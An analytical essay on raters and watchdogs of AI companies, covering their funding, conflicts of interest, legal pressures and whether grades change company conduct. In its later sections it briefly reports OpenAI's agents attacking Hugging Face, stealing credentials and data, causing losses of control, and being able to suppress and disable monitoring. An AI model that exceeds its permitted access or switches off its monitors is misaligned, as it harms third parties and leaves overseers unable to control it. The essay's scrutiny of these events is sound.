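The Future of Life Institute's largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency in 2021. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile of the group, values the gift at $665.8 million. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* puts the proceeds from selling it at about $500 million.

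The gift came without conditions, so it protects the institute from its donor as well as from the companies. Buterin has since said he is no longer closely aligned with the institute, because it moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. The institute can carry on regardless because it has an endowment. An older version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page shows that it spent about $17 million in 2024 and raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors. It covered the difference from its endowment, and did so again in 2025, when it spent $46.2 million. It can therefore offend almost anyone without losing much income, but donors also have little influence over it if its judgment is poor.

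Two supporters of the Future of Life Institute have ties to companies it grades. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants soon after its founding in 2014, years before he started xAI. The F that xAI received in 2026 shows no sign of favour. Jaan Tallinn, a past donor, is one of the institute's five directors, and he led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic has the best grade in the institute's AI Safety Index. Readers of the Index should know about Tallinn's investment, but it isn't needed to explain the result, because outside reviewers choose the grades and the other main raters also put Anthropic first among the large American developers.

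The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, has denied that Musk funds his group, but that leaves open who does. The same question applies to SaferAI and the Stanford index, since nonprofits and university projects can take money from the companies they rate.

Credit-rating agencies are the best-known raters with a financial conflict of interest. Moody's and S&P earn most of their rating fees from the companies and governments whose debt they rate, and a borrower that expects a poor rating from one agency can try another. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top ratings to thousands of mortgage securities they later downgraded.

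The comparison with AI raters is limited because AI companies don't commission the Future of Life Institute's grades, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Donations may even create the opposite pressure, since people who give to AI safety groups are probably already worried about AI and may prefer to support a rater that finds problems. That could make all the grades too harsh, but it wouldn't obviously favour one company over another.

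AI companies can refuse to cooperate with raters. The Future of Life Institute grades them anyway, which limits their leverage, but the Stanford team left most of the companies that declined unscored. A rater that can't easily proceed without a company's help has more reason to avoid offending it.

### The testers that companies pay

Outside evaluators who test models before release more often take payment from the company they are examining. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had commissioned tests from organisations with no financial or governance ties to them. In a follow-up question, it asked about each tester's financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on the company.

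OpenAI named eight testers in its first answer and sorted some of them in its second:

| Testers | No financial ties | No governance ties | No material commercial dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK government institutes, METR | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
| Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio | Not claimed | Claimed | Not claimed |
| Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not claimed |

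OpenAI also gives testers free use of its models when they need it, and doesn't count this as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind answered yes to the first question and explained in its answer to the second that it pays testers for their time. It said it checks their independence beforehand and that payment never depends on what they conclude. Anthropic and Meta named outside testers too, but the published survey has no answer from either about those testers' ties.

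OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all name Apollo Research in their answers. A tester with several clients depends less on any one of them, but it still depends on the industry as a whole for work.

These ties matter because raters give companies credit for outside testing. The institute praised OpenAI's outside testing but warned that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limit testers' independence. Reviewers can use the survey question to discount a paid test, but only if companies answer it.

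### SaferAI and the G42 framework

SaferAI has an organisational conflict of interest because it helped write G42's safety framework and then ranked that framework third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes, one of them attached to the results.

G42 could have ranked high without any bias in the scoring. Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, also led the paper that supplied its criteria. If SaferAI gave G42 advice based on the same ideas, G42's framework would contain more of what SaferAI later looked for. The score would then be accurate, but it would partly measure whether G42 had followed SaferAI's advice.

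G42 ranks where it does because of its governance score of 38%, second only to Anthropic's. An experienced adviser could quickly improve the governance part of a framework by borrowing from older industries. G42 averaged about 20% on the other three dimensions, which would have put it fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at about 23%. If SaferAI had scored G42's governance 12 points too high, correcting the score would erase G42's lead over Meta.

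Because SaferAI disclosed its role, readers know to treat G42's scores more sceptically. Anyone who suspects favouritism can use SaferAI's published reasoning to compare G42's governance passages with Microsoft's or Amazon's and rescore them.

Disclosing the conflict doesn't remove any bias it may cause. The people who reviewed the scores were co-authors of the study, so they weren't independent of the conflict. The footnotes state only that SaferAI "contributed to the process of writing" the framework, not whether G42 paid for the help, how much of the text SaferAI drafted or whether the same people scored it, so readers can't tell how serious the conflict is. It also affects more than G42's own rank, because some of G42's practices count towards the peer ceiling that SaferAI compares every other company with.

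Hiring an outside scorer to grade only G42 would have addressed most of this at little cost. SaferAI could also have published the ranking with and without G42. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade G42, so its panel can't provide a second opinion.

### Grading companies and campaigning at once

The Future of Life Institute takes positions on AI policy, and one indicator in its Index records whether companies endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. It found that the only company leader who had signed was Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang. Six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI had also signed. The institute found no signatures at the other five companies.

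One objection is that this rewards companies for agreeing with the rater. The indicator belongs to the information sharing domain, but a company can openly oppose a ban, because it thinks one would be unworkable or would put less careful developers ahead, and still share everything it knows. The institute justifies the indicator by saying that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. That may be a good reason to want companies to sign, but it has little to do with how much information they share.

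In the institute's defence, it publishes its indicators, so anyone can disregard this one. The outside reviewers who assign the grades can ignore it too, and they evidently didn't give it much weight, because Z.ai received only a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI.

The indicator's possible effect is also small. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, moving from the worst to the best mark on this one would add about 0.07 points to a company's overall score:

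4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.07

That couldn't turn a failing company into a good one, but it is more than the 0.01 points that separate Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud.

The same objection applies more broadly to the domain's grading scale. To earn an A, a company should advocate "stronger safety and accountability standards" in public and to legislators. A company earns an F if its messaging "actively undermines safety regulation" or misleads the public. A company that opposes a particular bill because it considers the bill badly written could therefore lose marks for its opinion. The institute can reply that lobbying is conduct, and that a company which promises safety while fighting every safety law deserves scrutiny. That is reasonable, but it is a better argument for grading policy positions separately than for combining them with disclosure.

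Outside reviewers also help less if they have conflicts of their own. The institute says it chose its panel for expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. One of the seven members is Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, which worked on SB 53. According to a report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Encode also filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and has received money from the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode in connection with its dispute with Musk.

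None of this shows that Revanur graded OpenAI unfairly, and OpenAI came second of nine. But her grades are confidential, so readers can't compare them with those of the other reviewers. A policy that reviewers don't grade a company in such circumstances would protect both her and the Index.

### How easily the work can stop

AI Lab Watch depended on one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, and had no funding. He last updated it on September 15, 2025, two weeks after the last update to his other project, AI Safety Claims, which examined companies' arguments that their models were safe. The ratings went out of date because he stopped updating them, and both sites predate Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral pause commitment and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

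Raters can also face legal pressure. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in early August 2025. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute, so OpenAI was demanding documents from two groups that publish judgments about it.

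OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its legal battle with Musk. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the company wanted to find out whether competitors were behind its critics, and that it suspected Musk or Meta. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also reports him saying that delivery by a sheriff is standard procedure and that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 but had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

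The groups denied the ties and objected to how much OpenAI had asked for. Johnston said he would have told OpenAI that Musk didn't fund him if it had simply asked. Instead, he said, it demanded the Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups.

OpenAI had some reason to ask about money, given Musk's early support for the Future of Life Institute and Encode's brief in his lawsuit. Raters can hardly object to questions about their funding when they ask companies about testers' financial ties. But answering those questions doesn't require a watchdog to list the former employees it has spoken to. If employees expect a company to obtain their messages in court, they may stop talking to watchdogs, which would cut off one of the few sources that companies don't control. In August, the judge said the court was reconsidering its permission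 for part of OpenAI's investigation after seeing its scope, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI had requested, at least at first, but he said the subpoena still did damage. When he tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he said. Going without insurance is a serious problem for a small group that accuses large companies of breaking the law, because a single lawsuit could cost more than the group can afford even if it wins.

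The Midas Project made both of its SB 53 accusations against OpenAI after the subpoena, so the subpoena didn't silence it. It is harder to know whether other groups dropped a criticism or decided not to start rating companies, because they would have little reason to announce it.

### Safeguards and gaps

Raters use several safeguards, but no group uses all of them. These include refusing company money, bringing in outside graders, disclosing conflicts of interest, publishing the reasons for their scores, and letting companies contest those scores.

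A rule against company donations may soon need to cover nonprofits tied to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, shares all but one of its board members with OpenAI, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. A rater that accepted the foundation's grants would have a financial tie to OpenAI.

Conflict rules also need to cover what happens after someone discloses a conflict. A rater could require anyone who has advised a company, invested in it or faced it in court to step aside from scoring it, and could publish the names of those who do. The Securities and Exchange Commission enforces conflict-of-interest rules for credit-rating agencies in the United States, but no regulator sets similar rules for AI scorecards.

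Better conflict-of-interest rules wouldn't have kept AI Lab Watch up to date or helped the Midas Project get insurance. To avoid such problems, small raters would need steadier funding, a second person who can take over the work, and a shared legal defence fund. Large donors could pay for all three, but raters would then depend on those donors more.

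## Whether ratings make companies answer for their conduct

Raters of AI companies hope that a bad score will push a company to behave better, but they can't fine anyone or take away a company's customers. For a rating to improve safety, four things have to be true:

1. The rating tracks something that matters for safety.
2. Someone with influence over the company uses it.
3. That audience can make a badly rated company bear a cost.
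4. The company responds by changing what it does, not only what it publishes.

The conclusion depends on all four conditions, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). An accurate grade would not affect companies' conduct if only other researchers read it. If customers punished companies for vague wording, the companies might hire better writers instead of changing their conduct.

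Existing ratings track openness and written commitments fairly well, and safe conduct less well. Mistral, which came last in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, disputes that they do even this well. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it objected that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers decide how to adapt a model and can add the controls they need. It also argued that open models, which outsiders can study, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

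Mistral has a point about safeguards, since a developer can't control a model that runs on someone else's computers. But a company that releases its weights can still publish its risk tests and a safety framework, and people who download a model can't tell from it which dangers its developer looked for. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the transparency index team, names DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as influential open developers that disclose little about their practices.

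### What ratings have changed in other fields

Chatterji and Toffel's *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010) found that companies can respond to a bad rating by changing their conduct. The study used environmental ratings from KLD, an agency that advised socially responsible investors. In the early 2000s KLD greatly expanded its coverage, so many companies received a rating for the first time without having asked for one. Chatterji and Toffel compared changes in several hundred firms' toxic emissions, which American companies must report to the government.

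The comparison matters because emissions might have been falling at all firms. If emissions fell by 20% at badly rated firms and by 5% at the others (invented figures), only the extra 15 percentage points could be an effect of the bad rating. Chatterji and Toffel found that badly rated firms did improve more than firms with better ratings or none. The effect was strongest at firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving, for example because they were heavily regulated.

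Law schools responded more strongly to the rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*, but not always in useful ways. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) drew on interviews with administrators and faculty. Applicants, employers and university leaders all paid attention to the rankings, so a school that ignored them risked losing students and money. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores. Some placed weaker applicants in part-time programmes that the rankings didn't count, or gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs to improve the school's employment figures.

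Earlier law school rankings also influenced later ones. The opinions of academics, lawyers and judges counted for 40% of a school's score, and many of these raters knew little about most of the schools, so they could fall back on the previous year's ranking. Expert panels that grade AI companies could have a similar problem if reviewers remember earlier grades.

Governments respond to ratings too. Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. Using data on when countries passed laws, they found that a country was more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered it, and that being on the report's watch list also made this more likely. They attribute much of this to social pressure, but unlike an ordinary rater, the United States can cut some aid to countries in the lowest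 tier. The finding is also about whether governments passed laws, which they may not enforce.

Fung, Graham and Weil explain in *Full Disclosure* (2007) why some published information changes behaviour and much of it doesn't. Readers have to care about the information, receive it when they are making a decision, understand it, and have a real alternative. The organisation that disclosed it then has to notice that people are choosing differently and decide that improving is worthwhile. If any of these conditions isn't met, even accurate information may have no effect.

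Restaurants in Los Angeles County have displayed letter grades for hygiene in their windows since 1998. A diner sees the grade while choosing where to eat, can walk to another restaurant, and is the one who gets ill after a bad choice. A business choosing an AI model usually compares price, speed and accuracy, and has to look up the developer's safety grade separately. It would also bear only a small part of the harm if the developer caused a catastrophe, so it has less reason to pay more for a careful supplier.

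Even the restaurant example is less certain than it once seemed. Jin and Leslie (2003) reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% after the grades appeared. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found that the result didn't hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, and illness then also fell in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

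### Did the transparency index make companies more open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the most direct evidence of any AI rater that it changed what companies disclose. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators because the Stanford team asked for it. They put this information in reports they wrote for the index, so its effect doesn't have to be inferred from a trend.

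But the effect didn't last at every company. In 2025 OpenAI and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing some information they had given the index a year earlier, and Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing reports. Unlike the overall fall in scores, these cases don't depend on how the index scores companies. If the index had made openness a habit, the companies would have had little reason to withhold the kind of facts they had already published.

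In their Stanford HAI article, members of the index team don't claim much influence either. They conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. Their evidence, a spread of scores from 14 to 95, fits this conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the same incentive can affect companies differently. A good score is worth more to IBM, which sells to cautious businesses, than to Midjourney, which sells images to the public.

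IBM may be the best example of a company that responded to its rating. Its score rose from 64 to 95 between 2024 and 2025, while the average fell, and it disclosed information on several indicators for which no other company did. It is the only company that described its training data in enough detail for outside researchers to reproduce the data. IBM also publicised its first place on its research blog, so it evidently thought the score would impress people. But its score could equally have risen because IBM was already open and put more effort into its report.

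A study like Chatterji and Toffel's would help separate these explanations, but AI raters can hardly run one. They cover nearly all of the leading developers, of which there are only about a dozen, so they have no similar unrated companies for comparison.

### Changes that followed a grade

Whistleblowing policies are the clearest case of a company doing roughly what a rater recommended. In its Summer 2025 Index, the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. By the Winter 2025 edition, Anthropic had shared more details with the institute and promised to release a public version. Anthropic's governance grade rose in the next edition.

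Besides the grade, Anthropic faced pressure from a separate campaign by whistleblower advocates, who were asking all the large developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. California also enacted SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, in September 2025, between the two editions. The Index can't have prompted OpenAI to publish its policy, because the company did so in October 2024, two months before the first edition, after press reports about agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company.

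The cause of other improvements is just as unclear. xAI published the full version of its safety framework in August 2025, one month after a poor grade from the Future of Life Institute and three months after the Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for finishing it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect the same month. Since then, Meta has added loss of control to its framework, and Google DeepMind has extended its own to cover manipulation and the internal use of its models. The institute itself links the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

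Laws and ratings can also work together. A company that is legally required to publish a framework may use a rater's criteria to decide what to include, as G42 did with SaferAI's help.

The order of events can make a watchdog's advice seem more influential than it was. In early July 2026 the institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before giving many staff access. Within days, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI then promised tighter controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and much more spending on the ability to intervene when a model misbehaves. If OpenAI's grade rises in the next edition, it will look as though the company followed the institute's advice, but the attack is a far more likely cause.

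Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them now answer it, when at first there was hardly any interest. He may know more about those discussions than outsiders do, but he also has a stake in the Index's influence, and no company has publicly confirmed the impact he describes.

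The survey figures show only that the institute got companies' attention. Five of the eight companies it graded answered in Winter 2025 (63%), and five of nine did in Summer 2026 (56%), with Meta replacing xAI among those that answered. Answering the questionnaire is also one of the easiest ways to respond to a bad grade, especially when the grade depends partly on whether the company answers.

### The retreat from pause pledges

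The companies with the best grades have withdrawn or weakened their most demanding promise, which was to pause on their own if their models approached a dangerous threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all done this. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

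Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. By then the Future of Life Institute had published three editions of its AI Safety Index, and Anthropic had come first in each.

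Grading evidently didn't prevent the retreat, and the institute barely penalized Anthropic for it in the next edition. Anthropic's overall score hardly moved, and its grade for safety frameworks rose. The institute did recommend that Anthropic reverse the change, and it put the companies' retreat among its main findings, which the press then covered. But someone who saw only the grades would think that Anthropic's framework had improved, and wouldn't learn about the broken promise.

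The pledge to pause was the commitment that would have required the biggest sacrifice from Anthropic, and a rating that lets better wording elsewhere make up for its loss gives companies little reason to keep such promises. Still, a detailed framework without an absolute promise to pause may reduce risk more than a short one with a promise that nobody expects the company to keep. If the reviewers who graded Anthropic thought so, they were right to raise the grade.

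Chatterji and Toffel found that companies respond to ratings when improving is cheap, which may explain why ratings failed here. Pausing is about the most expensive thing an AI company can do, because it would lose customers, researchers and investment to competitors that carried on. Abandoning the pledge led to a few days of critical coverage.

Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute notes that in each case this support depends on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies offered to pause first or said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

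Their position could be sincere, since a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. It could also be a way to support pausing without ever having to do it. A rater can't easily tell which, but in either case a grade for a single company is poorly suited to the problem, which depends on what all the others will do. A government that could hold every developer to the same rule would be better placed to solve it.

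### Who uses the ratings

A company might ignore the raters and still respond to people who read the ratings. The table lists what five audiences could do to a company and the best public evidence that each uses ratings.

| Audience | What it could do | Best sign that it uses ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Object, resign or report misconduct | Tegmark's claim about internal discussions |
| Investors | Withhold money or set conditions | No clear example |
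| Customers | Buy from a competitor | IBM's decision to publicise its transparency score |
| Legislators | Turn voluntary practices into legal duties | California's expert report on frontier AI |
| Regulators | Investigate, sue or fine | No clear example |

Employees have power over AI companies because the companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But employees rarely need an outsider's grade to learn what is happening at work. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General quotes current and former employees of the company who warned, based on risks they saw from the inside, that rapid progress could lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

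Mediocre grades do not appear to have deterred investors. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all American venture capital. Half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which the institute had just given a C+ and a C. The two companies make some of the most capable models, which is a simpler explanation for the investment than that investors were rewarding safety, even though these are the two best grades in the Index.

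Businesses that could be sued over a model's mistakes have more reason than other customers to care about ratings. But they mostly need to know about reliability, data and legal rights, so they are more likely to press companies about the transparency index than about ratings of catastrophic risk. Governments also buy AI and could refuse to buy from a company with a failing grade, but none is known to have required a minimum score from one of these raters as a condition of a contract.

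Legislators have made the most consequential use of a rating. In June 2025 a group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended more transparency from developers and cited the Stanford index's evidence that the industry was opaque in important areas. State Senator Scott Wiener then revised SB 53 to reflect the group's recommendations. Members of the index team, including Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, helped write the report, so the index influenced the law partly through its evidence and partly through their involvement.

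Unlike the route in the four premises, this one did not require any company to care about its score. The index showed that voluntary disclosure was patchy across the whole industry, which was an argument for making some of it compulsory. A low average supported that argument better than any company's rank did.

Advocacy groups influenced legislation even more directly. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists three sponsors: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Sponsors of a California bill help to draft it and campaign for it. Encode's founder also sits on the institute's grading panel, but Encode's influence over the law came from its lobbying.

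Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published the card weeks later. That August, according to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025), British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Google had to face the accusation in public, but the signatories had no power to penalise it.

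Raters reach most of these audiences through journalists, who often want an expert more than a grade. After the Hugging Face attack, KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute how people would react if a foreign state had done the same. He replied that they would probably call it a dangerous act of cyber-espionage, and it would lead to an indictment or sanctions. His answer, which didn't depend on the institute's scores, made the attack easier for readers to judge.

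### Accusations under SB 53

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is the official who could turn a watchdog's accusation into a penalty. In February 2026, and again in September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. After the first accusation, Bonta's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By mid-November, neither accusation had led to a public case under SB 53.

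The office has not necessarily dismissed the accusations, since investigations are normally confidential. Both accusations also raise difficult questions about what OpenAI had promised, and a cautious prosecutor might not want the first case under a new law to depend on an ambiguous sentence. In the autumn, the California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

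Even a successful case might not cost OpenAI much. The September accusation alleged at least three violations, and SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for each, so three would bring a fine of at most $3 million. By comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI together account for about $183 billion of the venture capital that California attracted in 2026. The publicity and a court's ruling on how to read safety frameworks would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fine.

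Bonta seems to welcome outside scrutiny in principle. "The more watchdogs, the better. The more regulators, the better," he told TheWrap. He said his office was looking very closely at OpenAI and Anthropic, but didn't say whether the office uses any watchdog's findings.

The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that companies generally have to report a loss of control within 15 days if it leads to injuries or damage, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An attack that steals credentials and data but hurts nobody doesn't fit those categories well.

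OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. In August it proposed that the law require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to follow stronger cybersecurity rules during development. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. He also quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, who said the new rules could protect OpenAI by burdening smaller competitors, but might be needed anyway.

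OpenAI's request was a much larger change of position than any that followed a grade, but the company was responding to its own models' attack on another business rather than to a rating. It made the request a month after the attack, when it had strong reason to look responsible.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state relies on two older laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law allows public officials to act against a public nuisance, a condition that endangers the community at large. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes both claims.

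The California Attorney General doesn't cite SB 53 or any rater or watchdog on the complaint's title page or in its introduction. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff use violations of other statutes to show that a practice was unlawful. But the state presents the case as being about dangerous testing and misleading assurances, not a missing disclosure.

Besides a fine, California is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones Bonta calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would affect the company's conduct directly, which no rating can do. The court hasn't ruled on these requests, and OpenAI objects to being singled out.

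The state's reasoning does overlap with the watchdogs'. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while telling the public that its safeguards were robust. The Midas Project had made a similar argument in February about a different policy and model. Bonta's lawyers could have arrived at the argument independently, since comparing a company's words with its actions is the usual way to prove deception.

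They also had better evidence than a rater could offer. Hugging Face had detected the attack, and OpenAI had published reports about it and told the state about more than 80 losses of control. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint also draws on OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state read the company's disclosures directly and didn't need an intermediary to interpret them.

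Other officials took their information from the press. In August, several state attorneys general complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company hadn't confirmed that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Their footnotes cite Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware. By November, at least eight states had also sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous advice, and those cases too began with reports of harm.

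California would very likely have sued even if no rater had ever graded OpenAI. Raters may have made officials more receptive by arguing for years that companies' promises weren't reliable, but there is no direct evidence of this.

The lawsuit could still make ratings matter more. If California wins its deception claim, a company could face penalties for a false safety assurance even where SB 53 doesn't apply, and watchdogs that catalogue such assurances would become more useful to prosecutors. Companies might respond by making fewer assurances, which would leave watchdogs with less to check.

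California may also change the rules. Two days after filing the lawsuit, it published recommendations for AI safety legislation that include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Forlini that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules. Standards set by the state would address this basic weakness.

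State officials can also influence companies without relying on SB 53. OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, and they obtained 20 concessions in return. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about the restructuring, thinks the most important one is a requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security matters. OpenAI accepted that restriction because it wanted something only the two officials could grant, and raters have nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

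### Answers, but few costs

Raters and watchdogs have gotten some answers from companies. OpenAI replied to both of the Midas Project's accusations, Google explained why it hadn't published new tests for Deep Think, and five companies completed the institute's latest survey. Most of these responses probably wouldn't have happened if nobody had compared the documents and asked.

This is what Fox calls answerability, but it is weak because the companies decide whether to reply and how much to say. When OpenAI replied about its missing risk tiers, for example, it didn't make clear whether it had assigned them, and the Midas Project couldn't make it answer a follow-up question. Companies also replied more readily when a national magazine was about to publish the accusation, so journalists deserve some of the credit.

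No poor rating or watchdog accusation is publicly known to have led to a fine, lost contract or withdrawn investment for an AI developer. Some consequences would be hard to see, such as a researcher turning down a job at a company with an F. But if these were large, companies would presumably have tried harder to keep their grades up, and xAI would have had a strong reason to keep answering the survey.

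Formal power doesn't guarantee answers either. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company", even after Bonta had served subpoenas. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. When announcing the lawsuit, Bonta's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, so it was still seeking information that OpenAI hadn't provided.
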